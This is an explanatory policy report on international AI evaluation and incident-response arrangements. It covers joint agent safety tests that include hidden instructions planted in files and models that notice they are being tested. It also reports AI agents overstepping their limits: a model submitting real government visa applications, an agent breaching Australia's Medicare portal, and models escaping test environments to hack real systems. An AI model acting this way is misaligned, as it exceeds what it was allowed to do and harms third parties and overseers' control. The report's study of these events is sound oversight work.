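Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools so they could not do any real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but the agent would come across a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Others needed care, such as a request to post some tweets, one of which contained a password.

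The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, since these rates were far lower than in the previous exercise. But an agent could fail without doing anything harmful, by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. Translation made this worse, because a tool could stop working if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the code.

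The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on roughly 23% and 28% of the tasks. People also disagreed with each other about what counts as harm, which better software will not settle. For example, they disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. The testers concluded that they should agree on such cases before testing.

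Some agents appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. When asked to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a social security number, one complied and then advised the user to run such "simulations" responsibly. If models behave differently when they treat a task as simulated, tests like these may not accurately show how they would behave in real use.

Britain led the work on hacking and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two models 119 puzzles that required breaking into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model normally had ten attempts at each puzzle, and the testers varied one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results.

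Most of the test settings had little effect. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process in one attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), barely increased the number of puzzles solved. One model reached the lower limit on 81% of its failed Cybench attempts but did hardly any better with the higher one, while the other tended to stop early. Making the output more random worsened one model's results and barely affected the other's. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, as both models did much worse on Cybench than on the other set of puzzles, Intercode.

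Results also varied between attempts. On Intercode, one model solved 49% of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 57%. Trying each puzzle only once could therefore easily mislead a tester. Seah and colleagues found that five attempts removed most of the uncertainty that ten did, but the fraud and leak results come from a single run for each model in each language. The UK institute added that the models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their abilities.

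### A new name

The US centre hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, where members confirmed the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the official reason, that the network's priorities were evolving so that the science of measurement could keep up with AI. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that a draft document called the change a "re-focus".

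In February 2026 the members published eight points they had agreed on. Most were basic good practice, such as having a clear objective, making results repeatable, reporting uncertainty and considering different languages. They also published five open questions, including whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning explanations of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. The UK AI Security Institute reported that some people at the meeting pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk.

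### The first best-practice document

Members completed their first joint guidance in time for the Seoul meeting in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes these as organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The network's guidance builds on draft guidance from the US centre and covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers. It assumes that evaluators will use existing tests instead of writing their own.

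Evaluators should start by writing down their objective, such as comparing several models or assessing whether criminals could use one for hacking. They should then define exactly what they want to measure and explain why their chosen benchmark measures it. They should check that the benchmark is not saturated and consider whether the questions might have been in the model's training data. If they use an AI model as a judge, they should compare a sample of its marks with those of human reviewers. The second and third exercises strongly support this precaution.

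To make results comparable, evaluators should mark every model's answers in the same way, but they do not always have to use the same prompts. They should keep a prompt fixed if they want to know whether it works better on one model than another. To find out what each model is capable of, they may need to adapt the prompt to each one, since a model can do badly just because the prompt does not suit it. The American and British teams had taken different approaches in 2024, and under the guidance either can be right, depending on the evaluator's aim.

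"Capability elicitation" means finding out what a model can do under suitable conditions. The main danger is that evaluators keep adjusting their prompt until it happens to suit the test questions, and so overestimate the model. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. If a benchmark had 200 questions, for example, an evaluator might use 4 to see how the model responds, 150 to improve the prompt and settings, and the remaining 46 for the final score, without looking at those 46 until everything else is fixed.

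This makes the score fairer but less precise. If the model answers 70% of the 46 questions correctly, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 46) ≈ 0.068,

which gives a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. That is wider than any of the gaps between the three institutes in 2024. Members describe the proportions as a rule of thumb and advise evaluators to calculate how many questions they need, but a small benchmark may not have enough for both purposes.

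The advice on logging would let someone else check the work. Evaluators should keep everything the model received and produced, along with the AI judge's output. They should record the model's version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings, and label each run as a trial or a final test. The three institutes had found the cause of Singapore's low arithmetic score by comparing such records. Evaluators should also read some of the logs for signs that the model cheated, for example by looking up answers online, or noticed that it was being tested.

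The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, how a model tends to behave, or how much it helps people do things they could not do otherwise. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to testing agents. Members had made interpreting results a shared aim in their mission statement, but the guidance does not explain how to do it, so two evaluators could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

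Members published several papers of their own on the questions left open in San Diego. Canada's institute, for example, argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) said that members would next work on guidance, with particular attention to agents, but did not mention a fourth joint test.

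### Was the renaming a retreat?

Some observers saw the new name as part of a wider move away from AI safety. US Vice President JD Vance had told leaders in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names that year. The head of South Korea's institute said these changes had led to speculation about the network's future (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*). The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes a European perception of a full American retreat.

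The official texts give this reading some support. In their 2024 mission statement, members wrote of "potential global risks" and of minimising harm. When the British government announced the new name, it used the word "safety" only as part of the old name, did not mention risk, and presented testing as a way to build trust so that more people would adopt AI. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre's aims in the network are to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

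The other reading is that members chose a name that described what they were already doing together. All three of their exercises were mainly about testing methods, as members said each time. The first, under a US administration that supported AI safety institutes, used school arithmetic. The new name also suited a US government that disliked the old one, and the United States remained a member and hosted the meeting. Measurement is useful for safety too, because the comparable national standards that the Venice scientists wanted depend on it.

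The second reading better explains the network's work, although the first explains why governments now describe its purpose differently. That change could affect the work, because an evaluator who wants to reassure customers may choose different tests from one who is looking for dangerous abilities. The planned guidance on agents should provide better evidence of whether it does. Members could build on the 2025 exercise, which tested agents for fraud, leaks and hacking, or concentrate on how well agents do ordinary jobs.

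## Did the network take up emergency preparedness?

The network has adopted none of the five measures that the Venice scientists wanted states to agree on: model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires and a contingency plan. It came closest with incident reporting. Governments listed something similar at Seoul in May 2024 but had dropped it by the network's first meeting that November. Other bodies have since acted on some of the measures. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, the OECD has written a common format for reports, and American agencies have published voluntary advice. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China warn each other about AI incidents. No group of states has published a contingency plan.

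### What happened to the incident clause?

The Seoul text published by the UK government mentions "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" only as a possible step. In the trade press, however, Digitalisation World's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes* reported that the work "will include" monitoring such incidents "where they occur", which readers could have taken for a promise.

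Six months later the members chose the network's priorities, which ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes debut* (2024) sums up as "research, testing, guidance and inclusion". Members could still have studied incidents as part of their research on risks, but their later publications do not suggest that they did so together. The reports on the three joint tests, the points they agreed on in February 2026 and the guide of July 2026 all concern how to evaluate a model. Members have agreed, for example, that evaluators should keep detailed logs, but they have not published any agreement on whom an evaluator should call if the logs show that the model broke into somebody else's computer.

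The members have not explained why they dropped the clause. They may have been content to leave the job to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which already ran a public database of AI incidents drawn from news reports. The Seoul text allowed for this, since the first step on its list was "taking advantage of existing initiatives". They may also have dropped the clause because most of the institutes had no legal power to make companies report anything, and members had limited the network's work to what their mandates allowed. The second reason is probably more important. A database built from news reports can only include what journalists have already found out, and a government that wants to stop an incident from spreading needs to hear from the developer before then.

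At Venice, IDAIS asked for more than monitoring. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes two activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuous exchange between developers, researchers and governments so that all of them can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. The monitoring that governments mentioned at Seoul could have been either, but IDAIS clearly meant the formal kind, because it wanted national authorities to "commit to implement" incident reporting. It expected those authorities to design the system with outside experts.

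### Registration and disclosure

The network's members have not agreed to keep registers of advanced models. The United States had something close to a register under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU has the nearest equivalent today. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches a set amount of training computation or the developer learns that it will. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to file many services offered to the public with the internet regulator, but the regulator would learn little from these filings about a model that a company uses only internally. No international body checks that states keep such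 registers, one of the jobs the scientists proposed for the international emergency body.

The members planned to share research results with each other "as appropriate", but they did not ask developers to disclose anything. The OECD runs a voluntary system in which developers publish answers to standard questions about how they manage risk. The questions are based on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, described the system in a 2026 discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The answers are useful for comparing companies' policies but less useful in an emergency, because no company would publish a weakness that attackers could still exploit.

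### Which events count as incidents?

In December 2025, the month the network changed its name, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss how to prepare for serious AI incidents. They included staff of national AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. The Future Society, a non-profit, organised the meeting. Its summary, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, describes several disagreements over what counts as an incident. Some definitions require proven harm, while others include near-misses. Some cover only accidents and malfunctions, while others include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as when a fraudster uses a tool that imitates voices. The summary also describes disagreement about gradual effects such as widespread job losses, which have no single moment at which to report them.

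The EU chose a definition based on harm. Under the AI Act, a serious incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In October 2026, three American agencies, including the US centre, set out a definition based on behaviour in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA is the federal agency for cybersecurity. The US government now prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to AI, so the agencies call these events "SI control incidents". In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions compromise the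 policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the task or keep people in charge. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company.

A case Anthropic disclosed the same month shows the difference. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The model had left its assigned task without being told to, so this looks like a control incident, if 20 false applications count as "significant".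 It almost certainly would not be a serious incident under the EU's definition, because it caused none of the four kinds of harm.

The American agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent found a hospital administrator's password during a test, and the test happened to end before the agent could use it, that would probably be a near-miss. Near-misses can reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt, but a company can easily keep them secret because there is no victim to complain.

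The agencies' definition of a control incident has a gap. If a criminal hides an instruction on a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies count the agent's action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. People whose data the agent steals would suffer just as much as if it had acted without instructions. The network's members had tested agents for this weakness in 2025. Such an attack may still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both. An agent that makes unauthorised payments, or moves machinery when it should not, may cause only a control incident.

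Even the NSA, one of the three agencies, has described the boundary differently. Its press release about the practices says that control incidents involve actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026), a condition missing from the joint definition. A company that relied on the press release might decide not to report an agent that escaped its limits but did nothing further.

A broad definition, however, could produce too many reports. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. If each one required a full report, officials could easily miss the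 few that mattered most. The Future Society therefore recommends a broad definition under which companies would have to report severe incidents but could report near-misses voluntarily. This seems a sensible compromise, but it works only if someone other than the company decides what "severe" means.

### Who has to report, to whom and how fast?

The EU has the clearest rules on reporting incidents. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for these reports, starting when the developer learns that its model was involved.

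| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If a company learns on 1 June that its model has broken into a hospital's patient records, it must send a first report by 6 June. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A short first deadline makes sense because officials may still be able to limit the damage, even if the company does not yet know the cause.

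The EU's rules have two weaknesses as an emergency system. The first is that they may not cover incidents during testing, which is when models escaped in the cases Johnson describes. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, developers must report accidents involving released models but may not have to report those involving unreleased models, which could be more dangerous. The second weakness is that the reports stop in Europe. The AI Office belongs to the network, but the network's texts do not oblige it to warn Japan, for example, about an incident that could soon spread there. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so they might hesitate to share a report voluntarily.

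California's law on frontier models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, in addition to its 24-hour rule for imminent danger. As passed in 2025, the law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer that lost control of an agent for a week would not have to report it if nobody was hurt and no other part of the law applied.

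The federal government moved quickly in October 2026 but had not finished building a system by early November. Hoefer reports that the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the process for telling federal officials. The next day the three agencies published their key practices, which are voluntary, although the task force's word "must" suggests a legal duty.

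Three of the ten practices concern reporting. They ask companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also ask companies to prepare by running drills, setting criteria for how severe an incident is, and creating a channel through which outsiders can report problems. The channel is useful because the owner of a hacked website may notice an escaped agent before the agent's developer does. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Until they agree on a scale, each company has to judge severity for itself, and two companies could treat the same event very differently.

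American officials had been working on these questions for some months. More than 400 people attended the workshop in May. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin announcing the report on the workshop, still lists information sharing as future work. According to the bulletin, NIST has also yet to clarify how developers, companies that deploy models, and users should divide their responsibilities. This division matters because each sees a different part of an incident. According to The Future Society, developers know how a model works but may never see the harm it causes, while the companies that use it see the harm but cannot trace the cause. Their contracts often prevent them from sharing what they know with each other.

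Even a simple reporting duty can take years to introduce. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA missed its legal deadline for writing the detailed rule and then expected to finish in September 2026. On 10 November the rule was still waiting for White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The law covers a familiar kind of incident in a single country. An international duty to report AI incidents would probably take longer, since states would first have to agree on what to report.

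*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) addresses that earlier problem by proposing 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can compare their reports. Cormann mentioned this work in 2026 along with the Hiroshima system. The framework sets no deadline and does not oblige anyone to report, so it would complement the EU's rules but could not replace them. It is also of limited use while governments disagree about which events to include. If Europe records only incidents that cause serious harm and the United States also records harmless ones, the American total will look much worse, even if models behave identically in both places.

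The Future Society recommends that international organisations help countries share records of AI incidents, and notes that the Indian government has announced a national database of them. Neither the network nor the OECD would cover every country that is likely to have useful records. India is not in the network, Kenya and Singapore are in the network but not the OECD, and China is in neither.

### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

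In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China*, 2026). The two countries' presidents then met in Washington for two days but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Axios reported that the American side had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). When the presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

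This is the only new arrangement that would connect the United States with China, whose government has never taken part in the network. It would also partly answer Gillian Hadfield's question in Venice about whom to call. If an American model copied itself to computers in China, an American official would know which Chinese official to call, and the Chinese official would know that the call was genuine. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, because an escaped American agent might look to China just like a deliberate American cyberattack.

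A channel like this would still depend on what each government knows. Because the American practices are voluntary, a developer might not tell the US government about an escaped model, and the government then could not warn China. The Venice scientists had suggested that each state first create an authority that could detect incidents, and that these authorities then coordinate with each other.

The two governments would also have to decide which incidents "could affect national security". Each has a reason to interpret the phrase narrowly for its own accidents, because a warning may reveal what its models can do or where its defences are weak. They might find it easier to start with incidents that have already reached the other country's computers, since that country may discover them anyway. Kelly and colleagues write in their title that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".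 This seems right, because officials who have already discussed a dozen minor incidents are more likely to believe each other about a serious one.

### Tripwires and contingency plans

No two governments have announced a shared tripwire. Developers have made their own "if-then" promises, and the American key practices suggest that companies write a policy stating how they would respond to defined scenarios. A company might decide, for example, to stop a test whenever an agent contacts an outside computer without permission. Such a rule is a tripwire in the Venice sense because it combines an observable condition with an agreed action, but the company chooses both and can change them.

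Incident reports could provide the observable conditions for a tripwire between states. The Future Society says that neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law settles whether a report should automatically have regulatory consequences or only add to the evidence. Under the Venice proposals, at least some reports would need automatic consequences, because a tripwire obliges someone to act. But if reporting an escape forces a company to stop training, its staff have a strong reason to describe the escape as something less serious. States could reduce this incentive by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself and by protecting employees who report what their managers hide.

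The network's work would be useful here, though its members did not intend it for this purpose. A tripwire based on a test result needs a test that produces the same result in different countries, and the joint exercises showed how easily minor test settings can change the result. States would still have to choose the threshold and the response, which are political decisions that the network's members have never said they want to make.

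The contingency plan has made the least progress of any part of the package. Participants at the London meeting thought that the capacity to respond to AI incidents "exists on paper only", in The Future Society's words. The American practices help companies plan for their own accidents, and a line to Beijing would carry a warning, but neither would settle who takes charge when an incident involves several countries. In the same discussion as Cormann, Stuart Russell, one of the Venice conveners, argued that AI harms cross borders and need a coordinated response. Digital Watch's summary lists an international incident-response centre among the proposals discussed there. The centre would resemble part of the international emergency body, but so far it is only a proposal.

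### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia and the United States both belonged to the network, so their officials already worked together on AI safety, but the network had no procedure for one government to alert the other.

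The table shows how the arrangements described above would apply to a breach like this one.

| Arrangement | Would it cover the breach? | Who would hear, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Perhaps, if the breach counts as serious and harm outside Europe is included | The EU's AI Office, within 5 days of discovery |
| California's law | Probably not, unless somebody was hurt | The state's emergency office, within 15 days of discovery |
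| US key practices, published in October | Yes, if nobody had instructed the agent to enter the portal | Affected parties, the government and the public, but only if the company chooses to tell them |
| Proposed US-China mechanism | No, because Australia is not part of it | Nobody in Australia |
| Venice proposals | Probably, though the scientists did not define an incident | National authorities, with no deadline |

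Under the Venice proposals, OpenAI would have registered its model with an American authority. After discovering the breach, OpenAI would have reported it to that authority, which would have contacted its Australian counterpart through the international emergency body. If states had agreed to treat any uninstructed break-in as a tripwire, OpenAI might also have had to stop running the agent until it had fixed the problem. The contingency plan would probably not have been used, because the scientists meant it for severe incidents and this one did little direct damage.

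These arrangements would not have prevented the breach, since incident reporting begins only after something has gone wrong. They might have shortened the delay of about three months, but the scientists set no deadline, so states would have had to add one. A rule requiring a report within five days of discovery would have removed most of the delay if OpenAI's staff found the breach in June. If they found it only in September, better monitoring would have helped more than a deadline. The operators of the Australian portal could also have detected the breach, but the delay suggests that they either missed it or did not realise that an AI agent was responsible.

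Under the Venice route, Australia would also have relied on the American authority to pass the report on, and that authority might have waited for legal advice or wanted to protect an American company. The American key practices are better in this respect because they call for the company to coordinate with the affected parties itself. States could combine the two approaches by requiring the developer to tell both its own authority and the victim. Australia would then have heard directly from the company, and the American authority could have checked that the warning was complete.

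An early report might have helped other people more than it helped Australia. Anthropic's model filed some of its visa applications in August, two months after the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had reported the breach promptly, and an international body had sent a short description to other developers, Anthropic would have had a reason to check whether its test models could reach real government websites. Anthropic might not have acted on the warning, and its model had already filed some applications in May. Still, the strongest case for including minor incidents in a reporting system is that the same weakness can exist at several companies at once.

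All of this assumes there was an American authority to receive the report. In June 2026 the US centre could test models and give advice, but it was October before the White House asked anyone to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. So in June the United States, where OpenAI is based, had not yet taken the first step that the Venice scientists had asked of every state.

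## Did the network take up the safety assurance framework?

The network took up part of the Venice scientists' method but none of the obligations they proposed. In November 2024 its members agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, most of which would also improve a safety case. They did not require any developer to carry out an assessment or to pass one before releasing a model. The EU has come closest to the Venice framework, because its law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to punish those that fail to do so. Elsewhere, most existing arrangements are promises by companies.

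### Six qualities of a risk assessment

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) sets out the members' common approach. They published it on 20 November, the first day of their San Francisco meeting. They wanted assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

An actionable assessment helps people decide what to do. Members suggested that assessors could decide in advance how much risk is tolerable, measure the model against that level, and link the result to particular safeguards. The early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice would work similarly. But the members did not specify a threshold or say who should choose one.

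Transparency means publishing methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial interests allow. A comprehensive assessment uses several methods and connects a model's test results to the harm people could suffer once it is in use. Members also wanted assessors to consider how AI could help with the world's greatest problems. The network left room for "risk-benefit trade-offs", so a government could follow its advice and still accept a dangerous model because it expected the model to speed up medical research. Under the Venice proposals, by contrast, the developer would have to show that its system is safe, and large benefits would not make up for a weak argument for safety.

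"Multistakeholder" means companies, universities, civil society and governments all take part, including in interpreting the results. Company staff know things about a model that outsiders don't, but an assessment they help interpret is not an independent audit.

The two groups agreed most closely about timing. The network's members wanted assessors to repeat their work during development, before release and afterwards, and to watch for problems that arise when a model interacts with other AI systems. The Venice scientists had asked for monitoring after release to catch such problems. Reproducibility, the last of the six qualities, means documenting an assessment well enough for a third party to repeat it. Most of the network's later work, including its 2026 testing guide, has been about reproducibility.

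### Why a shared method is not a duty

Members wrote that each would "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" any assessment. Suppose that countries A and B both assess Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, and both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that it will help someone cause a major blackout. If country A tolerates a risk of 1 in 100 and country B only 1 in 10,000, A will judge the risk acceptable and B will not, even though they have the same evidence and both followed the network's advice.

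Any duty must also specify who bears the burden of proof. An assessment may show that Heron is safe, show that it is dangerous, or be inconclusive. Without a duty, the developer can release Heron whatever the result. If a regulator may ban only models it can prove dangerous, the developer can still release Heron when the assessment is inconclusive. Under the Venice framework, the developer would have to show that Heron was safe before releasing it. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for frontier models.

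A duty would still need a shared method, just as a drink-driving law needs a breath test that gives the same reading everywhere. But the network can agree on a method without any country imposing the duty.

Governments had also promised to work on the limit. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU, including all ten future members of the network, committed to agreeing on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included models that could evade human oversight or help people make chemical or biological weapons. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe", according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. The UK government's *New commitment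 to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that officials expected proposals "over the coming months". Six months after Seoul, the network's members mentioned thresholds only as one example of a criterion that assessors might use, and they have not published a shared threshold since.

### Who took up the rest?

The table compares the Venice framework with the arrangements that governments and companies have made.

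| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold? | Who judges the case? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice proposals | Not specified | The national authority, with independent auditors and possibly other experts | No release |
| Network's joint statement | Nobody | Any member that chooses to assess a model | Nothing |
| Seoul company commitments | Each company | The company | The company has promised not to develop or release the model |
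| EU AI Act and code of practice | The law decides which models have extra duties; the company decides how much risk is acceptable | The company, subject to checks by the EU's AI Office | Fines or limits on access to the EU market |
| White House accord | Each company | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own arrangements | The company | The company, with outside assessors who can publish their findings | The company decides |

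#### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish safety frameworks setting out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

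This looks much like the Venice rule, but the company decides whether its model has crossed the threshold it set. It takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and it has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. It can change its approach later if it gives its reasons publicly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Venice conveners, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Four months later he signed the Venice statement, which describes such promises as a "patchwork" for states to build on and harmonise.

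OpenAI's recent decisions show how this works in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, chose stronger safeguards, and released the model. At the end of the same month, it halted the release of another model over safety concerns, so a company may well act on its own rules even when that is costly. But outsiders cannot know how often a company has seen a worrying result and decided to go ahead.

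#### The EU's duties

The EU is the only member of the network to have turned much of the framework into law for the most capable models. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's order. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. Unlike this threshold, the ones proposed in Venice concern a model's capabilities. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to those capabilities.

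The Commission's code of practice comes close to requiring a safety case. By the time a developer puts a model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a report justifying its view that the risks are acceptable. The report must state what safety margins the developer has allowed and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. The developer also needs independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It is also exempt if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any, which is a large exception because the field has few evaluators.

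Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, explained at a panel in India in 2026 how the Act involves civil society and other groups in drafting the code. Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* says the panel discussed the code as a possible model for international cooperation. It would be a more modest model than the Venice framework, because the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's approval before release. A poor justification delays a release only if officials notice it and act.

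Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). She may be right about released models, but whether the Act is sufficient for unreleased ones depends largely on the disputed exemption for research. The Commission may soon have to take a position on that exemption. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose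 agents had escaped from test environments.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the Seoul commitments, did not sign. Each company promised to create "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not hack into systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce it.

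News reports differ about what the auditors will check. Rugaber and colleagues write that the auditors will assess whether the company's controls work, while The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A safety case has to include an argument that the model is safe. An auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring software raises an alarm whenever it should, even if nobody has made that argument.

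Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories did not define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the main risks out of its audit. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the definitions are missing. The Venice scientists had at least specified the access that auditors would need.

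In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore arrive a month before there are any standards to check. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

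The signatories wrote that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Two weeks after the accord, around 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough to deal with models capable of cyberattacks.

#### Safety cases and assessors inside the companies

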